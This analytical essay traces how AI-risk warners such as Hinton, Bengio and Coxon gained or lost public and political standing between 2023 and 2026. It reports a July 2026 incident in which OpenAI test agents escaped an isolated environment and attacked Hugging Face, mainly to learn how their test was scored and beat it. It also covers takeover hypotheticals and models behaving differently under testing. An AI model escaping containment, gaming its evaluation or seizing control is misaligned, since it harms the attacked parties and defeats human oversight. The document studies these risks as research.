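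Many people in the industry have the opposite impression, that reporters are obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that journalists push claims about extinction at the expense of present harms. Both views could be right, because a few alarming articles can be very widely read while thousands of reports on new products go unnoticed, and studies that count articles give each the same weight. An early study found that British headlines about generative AI swung between great promise and imminent danger.

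If companies' announcements determine when AI is in the news, they also determine when reporters need someone to comment on its dangers. Reporters have more reason to quote the warners after an impressive product and their critics after a disappointing one. None of the studies measured how often reporters quoted Hinton, Bengio, Russell or Yudkowsky, so they help explain why the four gained and lost standing together but not why some gained more than others.

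### The slump after GPT-5

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that GPT-5 would feel "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. The model came out in August 2025 with the best scores yet on standard tests, but it had technical bugs, and OpenAI angered customers by suddenly withdrawing its older models. Many users thought it was a step backwards, and investors were already talking about a bubble.

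Two Trump White House officials drew broad conclusions from this. David Sacks, who led AI policy, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong".

A disappointing model is evidence about the speed of progress, so anyone who had heard a forecaster give a high chance of AGI by 2027 should have trusted that forecaster a little less by the autumn of 2025. But the reception of one product cannot prove that AGI is not close, and it has almost no bearing on whether people could control such a system once it existed. Russell told MIT Technology Review that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence", which is true of the argument he has made since 2014. It is less true of the warners' campaign as a whole, because the apparent speed of progress had brought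 them much of their audience in 2023. They therefore had little reason to complain when they lost part of that audience as progress seemed to slow.

That December, at the group's low point, MIT Technology Review published interviews with 20 researchers and advocates. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. They had not changed their minds about the danger, and they were more upset about Washington than about GPT-5. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse and described the officials' statements as "deranged and/or dishonest". Toner pointed out that the field had once expected AGI in many decades and now mostly expected it within twenty years, so a delay of a year or two hardly mattered.

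The slump did not reach every audience. California passed the first major American AI safety law in the same period. Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, The Atlantic published Wong (2025), *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, and described the industry's apocalyptic voices in its summary line as "harder to dismiss". In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults, and 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three percent thought that people would probably lose control of it. So the warners lost standing with the White House at a time when most Americans polled said they shared their fear.

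### The break-ins and the resignations of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack when they escaped from the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary of their account, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to beat it. Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models about a week after OpenAI did, and both companies paused some testing, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. That month more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

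On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old British researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

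Coxon's message had more than 100 million views within days, by Lichtenberg's count, and over 170 million about a week later, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. A very similar message that Jan Leike published when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's message on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days. Leike had been far more senior than Coxon, so neither the argument nor the person's seniority can explain why Coxon's message spread so much further.

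The public had become more receptive to warnings. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this to the events of 2026. Lichtenberg puts more weight on opposition to the new data centres that AI needs. A majority of Americans opposed them by March 2026, largely for reasons such as the price of electricity. But Sharma resigned during the months when opinion turned against data centres, and his message drew little attention. The July break-ins, which came after Sharma's message and before Coxon's, are therefore the more likely cause of the change, though three messages are too few to rule out luck.

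Luck may have mattered a good deal. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not there is new evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. View counts are therefore a poor measure of credibility, particularly as they include people who scrolled past or laughed.

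Coxon had one claim to credibility unrelated to his reach. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest. Critics had long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) discuss in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Giving up his stake made Coxon harder to accuse of this. His opponents instead called the resignation part of a coordinated plot to obtain regulation that would favour the biggest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Friends in the AI safety community did help spread his message, but Coxon said that he had made the decision alone and only then asked them for advice.

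### Washington's second answer

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slower pace that weekend, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Neither party had responded like this to Hinton's resignation in 2023. But the House of Representatives was starting a seven-week recess, and according to Understanding AI, any AI law was unlikely to pass before the new year.

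President Trump called the industry's demand for regulation a "hoax", Abraham and Kalia reported for Reuters. A year earlier, his advisers Sacks and Krishnan had attacked the warners' expertise, saying they were mistaken about the technology. That objection was harder to maintain after hundreds of agents had broken into a company, and Trump questioned the warners' honesty instead. His charge fits chief executives who might profit from regulation much better than it fits Russell or Bengio, who do not run AI companies.

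The White House did not hold that position for long. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting and ordered a report on AI risk, including the control of models. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that had started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations for the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin blame this mostly on the break-ins and the backlash that followed, and partly on the fund's own mistakes, such as alienating donors with partisan moves. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

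The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and shares in AI companies fell sharply because investors expected tighter rules. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 percent of respondents saw AI as a threat to American workers and 73 percent thought that technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. Voters could hold both opinions without having heard the arguments that AI might cause extinction, so the election result doesn't show that they accepted those arguments.

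Surveys of researchers from that autumn are small or thinly reported. Between 1 and 9 October, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Thirty percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent thought it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same poll, with the figure combining those who wanted to slow and those who wanted to stop. Without an earlier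 survey that used the same questions, nobody can say how much the break-ins had changed researchers' views.

### Trust in the warners, or only concern?

The break-ins gave people a good reason to trust the warners' argument more. OpenAI's agents attacked a company to do well on a test, which is the kind of harm Russell expects from machines with fixed objectives. If LeCun was right that engineers would build in safeguards, such an attack was less likely, though not very unlikely, since software has always had security holes. OpenAI contained the agents afterwards, and nobody died. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 1 but probably not large, and it is about the same for all four warners because they share this part of the argument.

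The visible evidence is mixed on whether people came to trust the warners more. Some of it suggests they gained standing. Joe Rogan, whose podcast has one of the largest audiences in America, interviewed Kokotajlo. Reporters also turned to Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that the most likely outcome was everyone on the planet dying. But the same report also featured Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who compared untestable claims to religious arguments, and a biologist and computer scientist who explained why a lethal virus is so hard to make.

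Much of the new attention went to people other than the four. CNN, CBS and Fox News all interviewed Coxon, and the Los Angeles Times built *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) around him and Hubinger, both of whom had learned what they knew inside an AI company. Bloomberg asked the same question in an article that Insider.gr published in Greek. The article described Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the most extreme version of the fear and took its estimate of the danger from surveys of experts and practised forecasters. It concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the chances were disturbingly high. The journalist had become more concerned about the issue without relying on Yudkowsky's judgement.

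Opinion polls can't show whether the warners' standing changed either, because pollsters mostly ask about AI and AI companies, not the warners. In September CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which puts them closer to Amodei's position than to Yudkowsky's. To measure trust in a warner, a pollster would have to show random groups of people the same warning under different names, before and after an incident. If belief in the warning rose as much under an invented professor's name as under Hinton's, the incident would have raised concern about AI without changing Hinton's credibility.

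## What did Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind do for his standing?

Newspapers usually present Geoffrey Hinton as an inventor who turned against his invention. His change of mind may be why people listened, but any of three other things could also have brought him a large audience when he announced it: he was already one of the most famous people in his field, he was leaving Google, and GPT-4 had come out less than two months earlier.

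### Why he changed his mind

In 2018 Hinton told Ford that people should worry about other dangers. For much of his career he thought machines cleverer than people were far off, as 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* recalls. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to expect them in "30 to 50 years or even longer" and no longer did. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he had recently changed his view of how well computer systems could reason. He was impressed, among other things, that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny.

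He also told MIT Technology Review that the largest language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain. They learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and then adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it. Hinton had helped popularize the method in the 1980s, and for decades he had hoped that research on such networks would explain the brain.

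His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers, and a computer can copy numbers exactly. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, train each on different text, average the resulting changes to the connections and apply the average to every copy. Each copy then benefits from what all the others learned. People have to explain things in sentences instead, because the connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another, whose neurons are different. Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a large model can exchange billions or more. He has said he saw the importance of this while looking for ways to run language models on analog hardware, which would use much less electricity but would make exact copying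 impossible.

The argument about copying is the stronger of the two because it follows from how the machines work. The comparison of sizes is less convincing because a child learns to talk after hearing some tens of millions of words, while a large language model trains on trillions. A sceptic could say that the brain has the better learning method and that the model only makes up for this because it is trained on more text.

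Neither argument shows that a machine would try to take control. To make that case, Hinton relies on the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview with The Atlantic in which he imagined an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A cleverer one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people, but it might still take control because that is an efficient way to get things done. Russell and Yudkowsky had been making this kind of argument for years, and Hinton had mainly changed his mind about how soon it would matter.

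### Google, the press and the Nobel Prize

Hinton said he left Google because he was 75 and found detailed technical work harder, and because he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He revealed no secrets, and he wrote on Twitter when the news broke that Google had "acted very responsibly", though it was easy to see him as a whistleblower. His evidence was mostly the performance of language models that the public could try for themselves.

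Hinton was in great demand. Fortune (2023) reported his claim that he was getting a request to talk every two minutes, and that he was going to advise Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House. He was also quotable. At an MIT conference that week, he said that machines would learn how to manipulate people from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Courthouse News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* quotes his remark that AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running". He said at the same event that he was not sure there was a solution.

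In early May the rapper Snoop Dogg also mentioned Hinton at a conference in Beverly Hills. Allyn (2023), in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, played the clip on American public radio. Snoop Dogg didn't name Hinton but called him "the old dude that created AI", and that reputation was why people were interested in him.

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for early work on neural networks. The prize gave him new occasions to discuss AI's dangers, including his speech at the Nobel banquet, though neither it nor his Turing Award was for work on those dangers. On the day of the announcement he told reporters he was proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman. He meant Ilya Sutskever, who took part in the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman as chief executive in 2023.

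Reporters now mention his Nobel Prize when they introduce him. CBS News put the warning in the headline of *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* but opened the article with the night he learned he had won. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that the international press consistently mentions both the Nobel and his nickname. But the prize cannot explain his rise, because the nickname, the flood of requests and Snoop Dogg's remark all came 17 months earlier. It probably helped most with people who had never heard of the Turing Award. Finding out whether it also brought him more coverage would require counting the articles about him before and after October 2024 and allowing for the growth in all reporting on AI.

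### Politicians

Allyn reported in 2023 that Hinton had hoped Washington would understand his warning as well as Snoop Dogg seemed to. Bernie Sanders became his most visible ally there. In November 2025 the two appeared together at Georgetown University, where they warned about unemployment and criticised the lack of regulation, according to *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025). Ten months later Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing at the Capitol on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, a phrase quoted by Axios. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, who had co-written Russell's 2014 article, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

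The briefing took place on 16 September 2026. Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit (2026), which cites NBC News. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI had begun to design better AI.

This was not a hearing, and HuffPost Greece points out that nobody testified under oath or kept a transcript, so the public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards. Nearly all the attendees were Democrats. The only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said after leaving that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control of AI agents.

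Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be serious enough to act on. Reaching that threshold requires very little trust in Hinton. A listener who gives him only a one-in-ten chance of being right about a 10 percent risk, and sees no danger if he is wrong, already puts the risk at 1 percent. Kennedy's reaction is therefore better evidence of concern about the issue than of Hinton's credibility with Republicans.

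Congress was already worried before Hinton arrived. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* traces the alarm to Coxon's resignation the week before, and reports that the Democratic leader in the Senate had already demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI. The attendance is a poor sign of Hinton's standing with Congress as a whole, though Republicans may have stayed away because of the host. Hinton had not made it easier for them to attend, since he had said on television that Trump's attempt to prevent regulation was "crazy", as The Daily Beast reported.

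He has had access to other governments. He unofficially advises the British government on AI, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, and he has described a conversation with Shanghai's party secretary, a member of China's Politburo. His account is better evidence that he got the meeting than that he changed the official's mind.

The clearest sign of Hinton's standing with politicians came from the European Union. On 13 November 2026 the leaders of its 27 countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, gave the opening session to Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) confirms that both took part in the discussion. This is a clearer sign than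 Sanders's choice of Hinton, who already agreed with him, because Costa needed a speaker whom governments of the left and the right would accept.

The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, said that Hinton had presented himself as a scientist, not a policy expert, and had argued strongly for global regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said he had described "enormous risks" from "runaway AI". McCurry, in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, also reports that she compared controlling new AI models to testing new medicines. Hinton had told The Atlantic in September that American lawmakers responded well to this comparison, so she may have got it from him.

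Mensch got more of what he wanted from the summit than Hinton did. He asked for faster decisions and more investment, and afterwards President Macron called for the same things and von der Leyen promised a plan to fund Europe's "technological sovereignty", which she said needed at least €500 billion, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). As their next step on AI itself, the leaders agreed to discuss it again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Most of them had come to talk about catching up with America and China, so they would probably have favoured investment whatever Hinton said. He had persuaded them to listen to him, but apparently not to change their plans. The press picked up his most frightening word, as in Burne's (2026) report on the summit for the Irish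 Examiner, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*.

### Researchers

Researchers disagreed about Hinton from the first week. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but he thought simply saying "We're doomed" would not help, and he called his friend "kind of a pessimistic person". LeCun rejected the warning altogether. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, said such fears were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do and harmed practical work on policy.

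Gomez runs Cohere, an AI company, and had a commercial reason to say so. But O'Brien mentions that Hinton had invested in Cohere. Hinton could lose money if governments took his advice and slowed AI down, which is a small point in favour of his sincerity.

Margaret Mitchell's criticism was more personal. She had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out, soon after forcing out her colleague Timnit Gebru. Mitchell was upset that Hinton had said nothing at the time, despite his powerful position at Google, and that he now skipped over the harm AI was already doing "to worry about something farther off". Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own.

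Mitchell's objection weakens the view that Hinton spoke out of conscience, since he had kept quiet about other dangers, but it has no bearing on whether people will lose control of AI. Hinton could fairly answer that he didn't see this danger until 2023.

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that Hinton's change of mind did not persuade many colleagues, since the median researcher's estimate of the danger was the same five months after he left Google as it had been in 2022. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the surveys could have missed a small rise in worry, but they should have shown a large one. Researchers did come to expect powerful AI sooner, as Hinton had, but they had seen the same language models and could tell without him that progress was fast.

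### His probabilities and dates

Hinton has given many figures for several different things. The first two figures from 2023 come from a CBS News interview and a message on Twitter. In 2024 he gave two probabilities at a discussion hosted by METR, and he repeated the lower one on BBC radio that December. Fortune reported his 2025 forecast for AGI from another CBS interview, and Freedom Bunker quoted what he said in Toronto two days before the Dublin summit.

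| Date | What he was asked about or discussing | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A machine that can hold a convincing two-hour conversation | Between 10 and 100 years |
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | "20 years or less" |
| May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" |
| 2024 | Existential threat, in his own opinion | "more than 50%" |
| 2024 | The same threat, allowing for other people's opinions | 10 to 20 percent |
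| December 2024 | Human extinction within 30 years | 10 to 20 percent |
| 2025 | AGI | 10 years or less |
| September 2026 | Time left for Congress to act | "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" |
| November 2026 | AI more intelligent than people | "It might happen within 10 years", his usual warning until he heard a forecast of 18 months |

Hinton can consistently hold both of the probabilities from 2024, because one is what he concludes from the arguments alone and the other also takes into account that many intelligent colleagues disagree with him. Suppose he privately thinks the chance is 55 percent and the typical colleague thinks it is 5 percent. One standard way to combine the two opinions is to multiply their odds, 55:45 and 5:95, and take the square root, which gives about 1:4, or 20 percent. If he gives his colleagues' opinion twice the weight of his own, he gets 13 percent.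 Hinton has not published any such calculation, but his public range is about what it would produce.

Critics have mostly attacked his figures for other reasons. Jensen Huang, a founder of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's 10 percent was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. That objection would apply to any number, including 50 percent or zero. Others bring up his failed forecast about radiologists. The Guardian reported his December 2024 figure as an increase from his earlier 10 percent, although he had already given the same range that year.

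Hinton deserves credit for candour, since he volunteered the higher figure and explained why he usually gives the lower one. But most audiences hear only the lower one, which already allows for the views of less worried experts. A senator who hears "10 to 20 percent" and lowers it further because of those experts will count their disagreement twice.

His dates are more likely to damage him. He thought Congress had "maybe a year" to pass safeguards, but if 2027 ends quietly, people may remember that as a forecast of catastrophe within a year. In November, he was also credited with a forecast that wasn't his. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton, who had introduced him, said that he found Christiano's forecasts terrifying and would pass them on to the leaders in Dublin. Știrile ProTV then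 put the three-year warning in its headline as Hinton's own, and 24 Chasa also attributed it to him. Hinton's usual forecast had been ten years. If nothing has happened by the end of 2029, he may be blamed for Christiano's false alarm, though he had chosen to repeat it.

### Was it the change of mind?

In late March 2023, CBS News asked Hinton about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and he said it was "not inconceivable". By then ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both out, he had held the Turing Award for four years, and he had already shortened his forecast. Yet the interview drew far less reaction than his departure from Google five weeks later. This rough comparison suggests that the resignation itself mattered a good deal. It gave reporters an event to cover and freed him to say more alarming things, but those two effects are hard to separate because they came on the same day.

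Warnings about AI had a large audience in 2023 because of ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why Hinton drew so much attention after giving them for only a few weeks, when Russell and Yudkowsky had been giving them for years.

Fame doesn't explain the timing either, since Hinton was already famous in 2019. But it seems to have mattered a great deal to politicians. Coxon, who wasn't famous, reached a huge audience with a resignation message in September 2026, but two months later Costa chose Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to explain the risks to 27 heads of government.

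Hinton's change of mind gave the press a better story than fame or a resignation could have alone. It is also a sensible reason to take him more seriously, because he had spent fifty years on neural networks and had every reason to think well of them. He was therefore less likely than most people to be persuaded by a weak case that they were dangerous. Experiments can test how far audiences reason this way by comparing their responses to converts and lifelong believers.

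But by changing his mind, Hinton also admitted that he had been wrong. In 2018 he thought machines were probably at least a decade away from holding a convincing conversation. Five years later Bengio told the Associated Press that language models could already pass for human, at least on the surface. Having so badly underestimated the speed of progress in his own field, Hinton could now be overestimating it. Bengio had made much the same mistake and corrected it in the same months. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton but had no company to resign from, so his reception better shows how a change of mind can affect someone's standing without a resignation.

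## How have governments and researchers received Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell?

Governments chose Bengio to lead the main international assessment of AI's risks before the end of 2023, within months of his first warnings. Russell had been warning about these risks since 2014, but governments have mostly used him as an adviser, so officials' trust did not simply go to whoever was right first.

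### Bengio's argument

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay of 22 May 2023, Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argued that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a person. In his view, a computer that could learn as well as people would generally surpass them, because of the copying that Hinton also stresses and because it could read far more than any human. He added that engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concluded that someone could build a superintelligent system that acts on goals of its own, and that it would be potentially rogue unless those goals reliably protected people.

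Bengio claimed only that people could build such a system once they understood the principles, and he conceded that it might never do any harm. This makes his argument hard to reject, but a reader could accept every step and still put the chance of disaster at 1 percent. Bengio's own figure of around 20 percent must come from a further judgement about how companies, armies and criminals will behave.

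Much of the essay is about those people. Bengio thought the fastest route to a rogue AI was a person who deliberately built one to kill, whereas nobody intends the harm done by Russell's coffee robot. He noted that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months. He also described accidents, such as a machine that fixes the climate by getting rid of people, an example much like the one Hinton later used. He saw the same problem in corporations. Society wants useful goods from them but tells them to maximise profit within the law, so some pollute and then lobby to change the law.

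Bengio has since said that he "should have seen it coming much earlier". He already knew the argument in 2019, when he mediated between Russell and LeCun, but he did not believe the machines were close. He later underestimated progress again. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he wrote in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that it had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". These mistakes count against him as a forecaster, though in each case he had expected too little progress rather than too much.

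Bengio and Max Tegmark argued in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side beforehand, but the sceptics had gained about three percentage points by the end. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single audience.

### The International AI Safety Report

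The countries at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 agreed to commission a scientific report on advanced AI and made Bengio its chair. He wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The field was moving too fast for an annual report to keep up, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also issued an update on AI's capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in October 2025. A second update, on safeguards, followed that November.

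According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 people wrote the second edition, under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leaders. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers had to consider all the comments but could decide which to accept. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

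Britain's AI Security Institute supplied much of the staff for the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio's institute, Mila, supplied the rest. Neither governments nor companies could veto the text, and the writers could not recommend policies. Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for the report, though the team stated that it did not necessarily represent his views.

Bengio does not appear to have used his position as chair to promote his opinions, judging by how the report treated loss of control, the danger he fears most. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and attributed the concern to "a subset of researchers". It said that expert opinion could offer guidance where research was lacking but could not replace it. It also cited the 2023 statement on extinction,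 which Bengio had signed, and pointed out that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control, a caveat that an advocate would probably have left out.

The 96 experts who contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. It also describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. Bengio gives a similar reason for caution, but the report presents both sides of the dilemma.

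The list of contributors is further evidence of his standing among researchers. Bengio signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised it for dwelling on speculative dangers. Narayanan still served as a senior adviser to both editions, and Kapoor was one of the writers. Their participation suggests that they expected Bengio to treat their objections fairly, though it does not mean that they came to share his fear of extinction.

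Bengio writes quite differently in his own name. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argued for the precautionary principle and complained of extreme risks that "we are still not taking them seriously enough". He also tries to keep the two roles separate in interviews. At the launch of the 2026 edition, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he discussed the findings as chair. He then spoke as a researcher when he called for an international agreement and when he answered "I really don't know" to a question about whether anyone would solve the problem of control in time.

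Bengio's claims are more credible when they appear in the report he chairs, because more than 100 experts worked on the text and a false or exaggerated claim would have had to survive their review. Readers of its finding that AI systems behave differently under testing, for example, don't have to rely on Bengio's word alone. However, he can't use the report to say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or what he wants governments to do about it. The disclaimers also let a minister praise the work without accepting his views.

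The United States did not back the second edition. An official from its Department of Commerce had sat on the 2025 panel, but Bengio said the US government commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to sign the final version. It gave no public reason. The Trump administration had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, so its decision not to sign probably had more to do with its attitude to international bodies than with its opinion of Bengio.

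### Critics, the UN panel and LawZero

The report's critics have mostly attacked its approach to safety and its choice of topics. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology called the report's conclusions comprehensive and informative. But he pointed to the contributors' admission that existing safeguards lack the quantitative guarantees common in other dangerous industries. This did not surprise him, because he thinks AI researchers confuse reliability, which is whether a component does what its makers specified, with safety, which depends on the whole system around it, including the people and organisations that use it. For example, a perfectly reliable model can still cause an accident in a badly run hospital. The report's following edition lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers.

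The 2026 edition omitted several subjects that the first had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and focused on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the scope was narrowed after wide consultation, and that the narrower report would complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

Bengio soon led that panel too. According to the UN, the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and in March they elected him co-chair with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines. The vote is a better sign of his personal standing than his appointment in 2023, because the voters were scientists and other specialists from every region. However, governments had chosen the voters and may have favoured people who already took AI risk seriously.

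The panel presented its first report to governments that summer. Five researchers at Umeå University criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complained that the panel had played down its disagreements, noting only that "no member endorses every point". They also said it had given more space to frontier AI and catastrophe than to the harms of existing systems, and that these priorities matched the research of some of its most prominent members. The critics did not name Bengio and said they did not doubt anyone's integrity. One of them, Virginia Dignum, was not hostile to the idea of a panel, as she had served on the UN body that proposed it.

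Their complaint about priorities is the most serious one for Bengio. His team had narrowed the International AI Safety Report partly because the UN panel would take a broader view. If the critics are right, the panel also covered the broader subjects thinly, and both of the main international assessments of AI concentrated on the dangers that most concern Bengio, who chaired one and co-chaired the other. He may be right that those dangers matter most, but the panel did not publish how it chose its topics, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reached that conclusion by weighing the alternatives. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had failed to agree on detailed procedures and set up the panel with a vague resolution.

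Tucker and colleagues also wanted every member to declare outside interests. Bengio's obvious one is LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations, some from groups already worried about AI risk. LawZero is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would have no goals in the world and would only explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. People could use it to check an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if that probability was too high.

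Bengio's idea goes back to his 2023 essay, in which he wrote that the safest AI he could imagine had no agency. Sceptics can object that a company would still have to connect the system to an agent to get much work done, and that a competitor could leave out the check. A malicious user could also do damage with the system's answers, and Bengio himself says that a malicious person is the quickest route to disaster.

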